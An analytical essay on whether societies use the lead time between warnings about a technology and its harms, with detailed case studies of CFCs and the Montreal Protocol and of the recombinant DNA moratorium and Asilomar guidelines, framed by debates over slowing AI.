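# Do societies use the extra time that slow technical progress gives them?

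## What it means to use lead time, and how one could tell

Lead time is the period between the first credible warning about a technology and the moment that technology can do serious harm. Governments, firms and scientists have had anywhere from months to decades of it. Eight cases, which are not a random sample, help show whether they used it: ozone-depleting chemicals, recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another), human cloning and embryo editing, nanotechnology, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), quantum-safe encryption (codes meant to withstand quantum computers), autonomous weapons, and artificial intelligence.

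People who want to slow a technology down tend to assume that the extra time will be put to some good use. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. Its signatories hoped that developers and policymakers would use the pause to "dramatically accelerate development of robust AI governance systems" (quoted by Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm in *How the State Built This AI Moment*, The New Atlantis, 2023). The broader argument that slower AI progress would make AI safer depends on the same assumption.

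*Managing AI Risks* (2023) calls for preparing well in advance for the largest dangers, and it cites climate change as a cautionary precedent because societies took decades to acknowledge and confront it. But societies had plenty of time to respond to climate change, which counts against the view that time is what they lack. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that scientists had known the basic mechanism of greenhouse warming for more than a century, and had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda.

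A society uses lead time if, during those years, it produces knowledge, technical protection, an institution or a binding rule that would otherwise have been missing or worse. The last condition is hard to test because it requires a counterfactual, a judgement about what would have happened with fewer years. Even if a committee meets for a decade and a parliament passes a law the year before the harm arrives, both might have done the same in a third of the time.

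### Where the time comes from

Sometimes progress is slow because the problem is hard. Physicists have spent decades trying to build a quantum computer large enough to break widely used encryption, which has given cryptographers years to design replacements without anyone having to ask for a delay.

Sometimes the warning about a technology comes after it is already in use but well before the damage. Lead time then runs from the warning to the harm, rather than from the invention to its widespread use. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how chlorofluorocarbons, then in wide use, could destroy the ozone layer. Parson groups this case with smog and acid rain, where scientists also worked out the mechanism only after the offending product or process was in large-scale use. He finds that such problems have taken longer to control and caused more conflict than harms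 with familiar mechanisms, because the science was new while the industry was already established.

People sometimes agree to a moratorium, a temporary halt to a kind of research or use. Biologists held one on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and the US government later suspended funding for experiments that could make dangerous influenza viruses more transmissible.

Success after a moratorium is weak evidence about what happens when progress is slow and nobody is worried. Scientists who agree to a moratorium have already noticed the danger, found each other and accepted some limit on their work, so they would probably use a spare year better than scientists in a field that is merely stuck. Some people also badly want a moratorium to end, and their impatience may contribute more to the success than the extra time does.

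### What the time can yield

The most modest product of lead time is knowledge, such as a measurement of a risk, evidence that a fear is unfounded, or a tested method of control. Technical protection goes further, and it includes substitutes, such as a refrigerant that does not damage the ozone layer. Lead time can also produce institutions and binding rules. An institution is a body with a mandate and a budget that keeps working after the original alarm has faded. A binding rule is a law or treaty in force whose breach has legal consequences.

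Declarations, principles and voluntary codes count for less. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) calls them soft law, meaning measures that nobody can directly enforce in court, though they sometimes create real obligations. A declaration therefore has some value, but it is easy to sign, and a signatory who ignores it mainly risks damage to its reputation.

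Worse, the talk may use up the time. Governments began issuing AI ethics principles around 2016. Doezema and Frahm quote the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which in 2019 accused companies of joining ethical debates to postpone or prevent regulation. By their count, at least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. This does not prove stalling, but having many sets of principles after a decade is poor evidence that anyone used the time well.

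Passing a law can also be a bad use of lead time. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators who write statutes for a particular new technology are guessing how it will develop, and that their statutes tend to be brittle and to favour established firms. He thinks general law on fraud, contract and injury already covers most of what matters. One of his examples is a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state.

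Drafting laws carefully may not help much. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", but courts still struggle to apply it to AI, as Lawfare notes. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses finance theory to argue that waiting has value in itself, because rewriting the rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong.

Much of Dickinson's historical evidence concerns media: the printing press, comic books, radio and video games. Those scares were largely about morals, and a society that guessed wrong could change its mind. The argument is weaker for a pathogen or a weapon, but it does explain why the definition of use includes "or worse". An early rule that protects people no better than having no rule counts as an output of the period, but not as use of it.

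### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known reason to doubt the value of a technology's early years is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by the policy analyst Adam Thierer on the Technology Liberation Front blog). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

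A technology's harms are hard to foresee early on because they depend on which products come out of it, at what scale, and what habits form around them. Later the harms are plain, but by then firms have invested, other technologies depend on this one, and users have arranged their lives around it. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

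If he is right, the value of extra time depends on when it comes. People may learn least from ten extra years at the start, when there is a warning but hardly any technology. One extra year shortly before deployment, with working prototypes to test and few vested interests to fight, could be more useful than those ten. A hard technical problem may well add mostly early years, when extra time is less useful.

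Collingridge described control as "difficult, and not rarely impossible", in a sentence that *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes in full. This allows for exceptions, and Parson found many in roughly forty years of risk management. Some new technologies can do harm in ways that are already understood. Chemists know how pollutants and wastes behave before a given product exists, so regulators can anticipate the danger, and Parson places most of the major successes in environmental and safety regulation in this group. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation were less clear, but a fairly small number of competent operators could build precautions into their equipment and routines. Public funders could withhold money from hazardous research.

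Problems arose with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people react to an invention, and fields so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. Parson puts cloning, nanotechnology, climate engineering and AI, half of the eight cases, in this last group.

Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable rather than giving up on control. That meant keeping alternatives available and preferring many small units to a few enormous ones, so that people could discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. On this view, the best use of the early years, when people know little about a technology, is to preserve options and leave the detailed rules for later. Collingridge used "lead time" differently, to mean how long a technology takes to bring into service, and he treated a long one as a sign of inflexibility. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and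 the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more readily than they engage with his arguments.

Winickoff and Pfotenhauer, writing for the OECD in 2018, add that early intervention can close off options before anyone has explored them. They favour "anticipatory governance", which combines foresight with public involvement while research is still under way. David Guston, who supports the idea and contributed to their chapter, concedes that it does not resolve the dilemma but presents it as the best hope of coping with the problem.

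### The pacing problem and its critics

A simpler diagnosis is the "pacing problem", the idea that law cannot keep up with technology. According to Thierer, the writer Larry Downes stated it best in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer regards Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem that puts more stress on social causes.

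Whether extra lead time helps lawmakers depends on why law lags behind technology. If law moves at its own steady pace and technology outruns it, slowing the technology narrows the gap more or less automatically. If lawmakers lack knowledge, slowing the technology may also delay the evidence they are waiting for, and they could know little more after a longer wait than they did at the start.

Some scholars reject the picture of a race between law and technology. Doezema and Frahm think it is false that law trails behind technology, a story they call the "law-lag narrative", using a term from the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff. They argue that governments have promoted AI from early on, through national strategies since at least 2017, tax breaks in Britain and, in May 2023, $140 million from the US National Science Foundation for seven new research institutes. A post from the University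 of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) adds that by the time a technology reaches maturity, meaning it works well enough for people to deploy it at a scale that matters, the legal arrangements over who controls the underlying knowledge may be hard to change.

In *Does Technology Drive Law?*, Jones (2017) examined whether the properties of a technology drive the law by comparing legal responses to printing, cameras, computers, drones and the internet in different places and periods. If they did, each technology should have met much the same legal response everywhere. The responses varied a great deal, which Jones attributes to politics and culture.

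Legislatures may still be slow, but what happens during the lead time also matters. While one ministry studies the risks, another may be paying to speed up the technology, which may also become entrenched in those years. The think tank Demos Helsinki recommends early and frequent contact between developers and government, without forcing either to change speed. Jones's finding suggests comparing countries that heard the same warning about the same technology. They had roughly the same number of years to act, so if one ended up with much better rules, the length of the wait cannot be the whole explanation.

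### How one could tell

Suppose a chemist warns that a new solvent may damage the kidneys. Fifteen years later, a leak puts forty workers in hospital, and within a year parliament passes an excellent law with inspections and exposure limits. The law might have been just as good without the long wait, in which case a leak in year three would have brought the same law in year four. Or the exposure limits might have come from a decade of toxicology, and a law in year four would have set them far too high. The dates are consistent with both explanations, so one has to find out whether the drafters relied on something that took years to produce.

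The absence of a disaster is also a bad measure of whether people used their time. Before the early recombinant DNA work, and before new particle colliders started up, experts examined whether the research might cause a catastrophe. The research went ahead and no catastrophe followed. Parson allows that the assessments may have been sound, or that they may have been closer to a formality and everyone was lucky.

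Clear examples of foresight are scarce. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) reports 10 to 20 hours of research on 20 leads about people who had acted against a problem a decade or more ahead, and it found no clear case. It lists six that might qualify on closer study, including quantum-safe cryptography and efforts against antibiotic resistance. The search was brief and its criteria were very strict. People had to have acted decades ahead, without broader scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were working. Because the survey looked for action without broader scientific concern, which prompted several of the eight cases, it is better evidence that lone foresight is rare than that societies ignore public warnings.

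Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. When did someone give the first credible warning?
2. When could the technology do serious harm? For some technologies this date is in dispute or still lies ahead.
3. What did people produce in between?
4. What triggered it? Often the candidate is a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or discovery that moves an issue up the political agenda.
5. What would fewer years have changed?

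Nobody can observe the answer to the last of these questions, but there is usually some evidence. Test results or draft rules from before the trigger may appear in the final text. Another country or firm may have acted sooner on the same warning. The pace of the work once it began is also evidence. If negotiators had fifteen years and finished in eighteen months, they did not need most of that time, unless the talks drew on earlier research. If engineers needed twelve of the fifteen years to build and test a replacement, five years would have left them with only a prototype.

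## Ozone-depleting chemicals: thirteen years from warning to treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed the first in the 1920s as nontoxic, nonflammable replacements for refrigerants such as ammonia. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, insulating foam, cleaning solvents for electronics and, above all, spray cans. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air*, a history of DuPont's conduct by Maxwell and Briscoe (1997).

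When Molina and Rowland published their warning in June 1974, CFCs had been mature for decades and had a large industry behind them. They were at the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is hard to control. Any lead time came from how slowly the atmosphere responds.

### Why the damage comes late

Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule apart, so it survives long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where most of the planet's ozone is. Ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom, which destroys ozone in two steps:

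Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. As the ozone thins, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts. Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica. The UN's Ozone Secretariat explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps cold air there, and that clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere amplify the loss.

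CFCs take roughly three years to reach the stratosphere at middle latitudes and five to reach it over the poles. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) gives atmospheric lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two most important compounds. Much of the gas also sits for years inside refrigerators and foam before it leaks out. A government that waits for visible damage before acting will therefore face decades more of it.

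In 1974 scientists expected continued emissions to cause noticeable ozone loss around the middle of the twenty-first century, about 75 years away. But by May 1985 researchers had published evidence of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The warning had come at most eleven years before this damage, and governments had not yet agreed on a treaty. They did agree on one more than half a century before the severe worldwide depletion that later modelling projects for the mid-century under continued emissions. People disagree about whether this case is a success mostly because some have the Antarctic hole in mind and others the worldwide depletion.

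### A fast start

The paper drew little reaction. Later in 1974, at an event alongside the American Chemical Society's annual meeting, Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray, and consumers began to boycott them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York State required labels, and federal agencies proposed to phase out all nonessential aerosol uses.

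DuPont opposed this and asked Congress to wait two or three years until research had settled the matter. A spokesman said that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people. DuPont and other firms spent $3–5 million on academic studies of the theory. DuPont also promised to stop making the chemicals if "credible research" showed a significant threat, a promise that became important later.

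Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries phased out CFCs in aerosols, and by 1978 North American manufacturers had stopped using them except for essential purposes such as medical sprays. This was a large cut, since cosmetic and convenience aerosols made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. The first binding rules came about four years after the warning, before anyone had measured any harm.

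The restrictions on CFCs also applied in only a few countries. European governments had heard the same warning in the same year but rejected the American approach, and companies such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for spray cans. The amount of time available therefore cannot explain why American and European policies differed in 1978.

### How the middle years were lost

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the controls beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs altogether. The National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted that the ozone layer would shrink by 16%, supported the proposal. DuPont helped organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist it. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the lobbying was necessary, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans.

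Then the science began to seem reassuring. In reports from 1982 and 1983, the Academy estimated that only 2–4% of the ozone would be lost, down from an earlier estimate that Maxwell and Briscoe give as 16% in one place and 10–15% in another. The new Reagan administration had little sympathy for wider regulation in any case, and the EPA's plan made no progress.

This episode shows that knowledge does not always improve steadily during lead time. Researchers refined their models as they should have, but the revised estimate made the danger look smaller just as chlorine over Antarctica was building up to the level that produces a hole. The models predicted a slow thinning of the whole layer and left out the reactions on polar clouds, because nobody knew those reactions mattered.

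By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several possible replacements, but all were either too toxic or too expensive to sell against CFCs. As the prospect of regulation receded, the company stopped funding the work. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". This explanation is self-serving but probably right about the market, since customers had no reason to pay several times more for a substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal. HFC-134a, which later became important, was developed and tested in the 1970s, but no company produced it commercially until after the treaty.

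By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in American aerosol use, and industry expected growth of several per cent a year to continue indefinitely. The early ban had lowered emissions for a few years, but nobody had used that time to prepare the next step.

### The convention, the hole and the protocol

The UN Environment Programme, founded after the Stockholm environment conference of 1972, continued its slow work on protecting the atmosphere, which it had begun organising as early as 1975. In March 1985 this work led to the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The convention gave governments a framework for later negotiating a protocol, which would set the limits on chemicals.

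Two months later three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every southern spring. No one had predicted the speed or size of the loss, and researchers argued over whether chlorine or some natural process was the cause. They were still arguing in the spring of 1986, when environmental groups demanded immediate cuts. David Doniger of one such group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, compared the coming emergency to Chernobyl. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

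Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before they had proof that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required a 50% cut in production by 2000. Almost immediately after the signing, instruments on aircraft flying over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, which firmly linked the hole to chlorine.

They had also agreed on a treaty that they could tighten. In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter, although the traditional models had predicted losses only in the long run. In London in June 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. They also created a fund to help developing countries, which pointed out that industrialised countries consumed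 more than 80% of the chemicals and had caused the problem. In 1992 President George Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. Later amendments added more substances, and in Kigali in 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that are harmless to ozone but warm the climate.

The treaty has universal ratification, and its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the count of the Ozone Secretariat.

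### Why DuPont changed sides

In June 1986 two DuPont employees, environmental manager Joe Steed and atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland, reassessed the science using up-to-date production figures. Most earlier forecasts had worried DuPont less, partly because the aerosol ban had held production down. With production rising again, nearly every scenario they ran ended in significant ozone loss. They recommended capping output at its existing level, and senior management agreed. In September the company publicly supported international limits, shortly after the Alliance had done so. Maxwell and Briscoe call this decision the critical moment of the controversy.

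DuPont said it was following the science. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, think the company's economic interests were at least as important, and the details support them. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The American aerosol ban had left producers with too many factories, and real prices had been flat for more than a decade. The substitutes were hard to make and required investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the old compounds.

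Nobody would pay that price while CFCs remained on sale, so the new market could exist only if governments created it. The rules also had to be international. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American regulation was coming unless industry acted, and a purely American rule would have shifted business to European producers, as the aerosol ban had. That ban had cost US manufacturers an estimated 20% of the world market.

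DuPont still wanted a slower phase-out than the EPA did, over twenty to thirty years rather than within ten. It accepted the 50% cut because it preferred that to a stricter US law. But less than a week after the Ozone Trends Panel reported in 1988, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. A manager testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may well be true, since the company had settled the commercial question two years earlier.

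The aerosol bans did little lasting good for the atmosphere, because other uses of CFCs grew. But they unintentionally made CFCs a poor business for DuPont, the company whose consent mattered most, and so made it easier for DuPont to give them up. European producers, which had kept their aerosol customers, did so later and reluctantly.

### What earlier action would have achieved

Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the world had begun to replace CFCs in 1975, straight after the warning. They went use by use, asking which CFCs could have been replaced with chemicals and methods that existed then or appeared soon after. In this scenario, aerosol use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 drops by 97% worldwide. Soft, open-cell foam is made almost entirely with other substances, and the use of CFC-11 in closed-cell insulating foam falls by half. From 1980, HCFC-22, a compound already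 in production and less harmful to ozone, replaces CFC-12 in 20% of its refrigerant uses. Better servicing of equipment cuts the remaining use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by another quarter. CFCs continue to meet the rest of the demand until the actual phase-out begins.

The researchers then followed each year's production separately as it leaked from products into the air, and worked out the combined threat to ozone with a standard index, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine:

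EESC = Σ (n × c × f × w)

For each gas, n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule, c is the gas's concentration, and f is the fraction of the gas that breaks down in the relevant part of the stratosphere. The weight w is 1 for chlorine and much higher for bromine, which destroys more ozone per atom. Judging from past observations, a visible hole appears over Antarctica when the index reaches about 2,000 parts per trillion.

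In this scenario the polar index peaks about 30% lower than in reality. That is roughly its level in 1985, when the hole already existed, so the hole still forms, but it is smaller and shallower. The researchers "speculate" that it closes 25 years sooner. Outside the polar regions the peak is about 20% lower and recovery comes about 20 years earlier. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, as Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed in 1975. The early cuts would have avoided the equivalent of 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, about 16% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in that period.

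The result depends on how much the early action removes. Willi and colleagues change only the CFCs, and only in part. They leave halons (used in fire extinguishers), carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and methyl bromide on their historical paths, although these gases contribute a good deal to the index and the real treaty later restricted them. They also assume that most refrigeration keeps using CFCs into the late 1980s.

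Willi and colleagues conclude that the 1974 warning came too late to prevent the hole. Their calculation supports only the narrower claim that the substitutions they consider feasible for CFCs alone would not have prevented it. They call their assumptions conservative and invite others to try stronger ones. But a faster and wider phase-out would have been hard for governments in the late 1970s. They would have had to act without the evidence of a hole, a scientific consensus or a credible estimate of the cost, because nobody had yet developed the replacements.

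Even the cautious scenario relies a little on hindsight. Some of the methods that Willi and colleagues cite as evidence of feasibility date from 1988 and 1989. These include a cleaning fluid made from orchard and forest products, which Bell Laboratories and AT&T found after one year of research, and a German process that halved the CFC-12 in insulating foam. Willi and colleagues assume that engineers who found these methods quickly under pressure could have done so just as quickly a decade earlier. That is plausible, and it implies that engineers lacked the methods in 1978 because they were under too little pressure to find them.

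The delay caused lasting environmental harm. Chlorine levels over the poles have been above the highest value in the Willi scenario for three decades.

### What the early years supplied, and whether the treaty needed the hole

If Molina and Rowland had published in 1984 instead of 1974, Farman's group would still have found the ozone hole in 1985, because the British measurements did not depend on the CFC theory. But scientists would have had barely a year of research on chlorine to help explain it, instead of a decade. There would have been no Vienna Convention to attach a protocol to, DuPont would have had no list of candidate substitutes, and American producers would have had a healthy aerosol business to defend. The industry-wide system for reporting CFC production, which DuPont helped develop, would probably not have existed either, so Steed and McFarland would have lacked the figures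 that changed their minds. A treaty within 28 months of the discovery is hard to imagine under those conditions.

If the warning had still come in 1974 but the years from 1980 to 1985 had been skipped, much less would have been lost. Atmospheric scientists did valuable work in that period, including a three-volume assessment that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) published in 1985, and diplomats needed some of the time to negotiate in Vienna. But there was almost no progress on substitutes or regulation. When industry finally committed itself in 1986, it said it could develop replacements within five years, roughly the time it had just let pass. Some users moved faster. The American food-packaging industry agreed in May 1988 to stop using CFC-12 within a year, and electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning,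 without waiting for DuPont's substitutes.

It is harder to say whether governments would have signed without the hole. Maxwell and Briscoe describe it as "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", which is convincing because progress had stalled for years before it. The frightening image of a hole in the sky got the attention of the press and the public in a way that a declining trend never had. It also had the advantage of doing so before most people had suffered any harm.

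However, diplomats had finished the Vienna Convention two months before the hole was reported. Steed and McFarland based their conclusion on rising production and on models that could not reproduce the hole. The northern losses that the Ozone Trends Panel reported in 1988 would also have caused alarm by themselves, if a panel had been looking for them. Without the hole, there would most likely still have been a treaty, but a weaker one or one that came later, perhaps by several years. Because CFCs last so long, several more years of growth in production would have done serious damage.

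Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty required political will, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. The incentives were unusually favourable. Fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the business and stood to gain from the change, while the cost was spread over millions of buyers, for whom the CFC was a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator. Willi and colleagues remark that few consumers noticed the switch. CFCs were an entrenched technology that turned out to be cheap to replace, but nobody could be sure of that in 1980 because there had been no reason to try. The EPA later estimated that full implementation of the treaty will spare people in the United States more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million deaths from it.

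### The exemption for feedstocks

The treaty has worked well. In its 2022 assessment, the UN's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the smallest in five years, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, and notes that ozone concentrations inside it stayed above those of the worst years of the early 2000s.

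A more lasting problem is that the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Governments accepted this exemption because they assumed that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape into the air and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, find that typically 3.6% escapes, about seven times as much, and that production has been rising.

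They projected emissions to 2100 at the current rate of leakage and compared the result with the 0.5% case. Without further measures, the ozone layer at middle latitudes recovers about seven years later (range six to eleven). The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* applies the same seven-year delay to the whole layer, which would then recover around 2073.

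Seven years is about a third of the 20 that Willi and colleagues think the world could have gained at middle latitudes by acting in 1975, and governments can still avoid the loss. They have a working institution whose scientists have warned them of the problem decades ahead. EIA International, an environmental campaign group, reports that the treaty's members discussed it tensely for hours without reaching a decision. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the members did agree on $695 million for 2027–2029 for the fund that helps developing countries comply, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few, or on better licensing and data reporting.

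The executive summary of the 2026 UN assessment is out, and the full scientific report is due at the end of the year, according to the project page of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency (*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

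## Recombinant DNA: a short pause that produced working rules

Biologists went from a published warning about recombinant DNA to working safety rules in less than three years. They seemed to have less time than the ozone negotiators. CFCs do their damage over decades, but a laboratory might have built a dangerous microbe, if one was possible, within months of thinking of it.

### The technique and the fear

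Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled in the laboratory from the DNA of different organisms. The method depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. Some leave short overhanging tails, or "sticky ends", and two pieces with matching tails will join even if they came from different species. Researchers typically spliced the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiplied, they copied the foreign DNA too. By mid-1974 researchers had done this with DNA from frogs and fruit flies.

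*E. coli* was a worrying choice of host. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) pointed out that strains of the bacterium live in the human intestine and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. New DNA might therefore spread among people, animals or plants. A plasmid could carry antibiotic resistance into a germ that was still treatable, or tumour virus DNA could get into gut bacteria and cause more cancer.

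Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already faced this objection to his own work. In June 1971 Bob Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned Berg to ask why he planned to put DNA from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but he talked it over with friends and colleagues and abandoned the experiment a few months later (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

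### From a conference talk to federal guidelines

The public warning grew out of a conference talk, not an accident. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Graduate students in the audience asked for action (Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025). The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, and *Science* printed their letter in September. The Academy asked Berg to form a committee.

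The committee published its own letter in July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

1. giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
2. linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

Experiments with other animal DNA could continue but needed careful thought. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a body to study the hazards and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories, who included Boyer and other inventors of the technique, admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's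 *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The meeting was held at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. The participants then argued over it section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could proceed under suitable precautions. This ended the moratorium after seven months, except for a short list of experiments that still looked too dangerous.

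The NIH committee, which had existed since October 1974, needed longer. Singer describes the guidelines as the product of a year and a half of intensive work. NIH (1976) released them on 23 June 1976, and they took effect the same day. Until then, researchers had the less strict Asilomar recommendations to work from.

### Matching containment to risk

The participants at Asilomar agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of an experiment, and that the estimates should change as evidence came in. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

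| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacterial species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
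| High | Work whose product could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and plasmids |

The weakened bacteria and plasmids provided biological containment. They could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so a spill would matter much less. During the conference, participants held unscheduled workshops to design these bacteria and plasmids, which they expected to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Some experiments were still off limits, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

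NIH kept this structure, with physical containment running from P1 to P4, and enforced it through its grants. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the researchers they funded. The guidelines were not legally binding, but a university laboratory that depended on federal money could not easily ignore them.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that by 1978 NIH had found the first version of its guidelines unnecessarily restrictive. The December 1978 revision included a procedure for further changes: public notice at least 30 days ahead, an open committee meeting, and a decision by the NIH director. NIH loosened the guidelines twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted work with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, wanted to go further and make the guidelines voluntary, but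 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Why a few months were enough

The historian Luis Campos, who helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that the original conference "gets invoked in all these different ways". Anyone hoping to copy it, for AI or anything else, would need to know which of its conditions mattered.

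The field was small. Berg's committee knew of "several groups" planning such experiments, and several of the technique's developers had signed the letter. Cobb notes that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate, so the moratorium needed the cooperation of relatively few people. Many of those in the United States depended on one funder, which could make the agreement a condition of their next grant.

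The moratorium also required little of scientists. They could tell from the two descriptions whether a planned experiment was on the list, and most other work continued. The promised meeting gave those who complied an approximate end date, and it produced rules for resuming the experiments rather than an extension of the halt.

A much longer pause might not have held. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled that a colleague suspected the Americans of creating a "closed shop", in which they would continue their own experiments while keeping everyone else out. James Watson had signed the letter, but by the time of the conference he thought there was no danger and that researchers should get on with their work.

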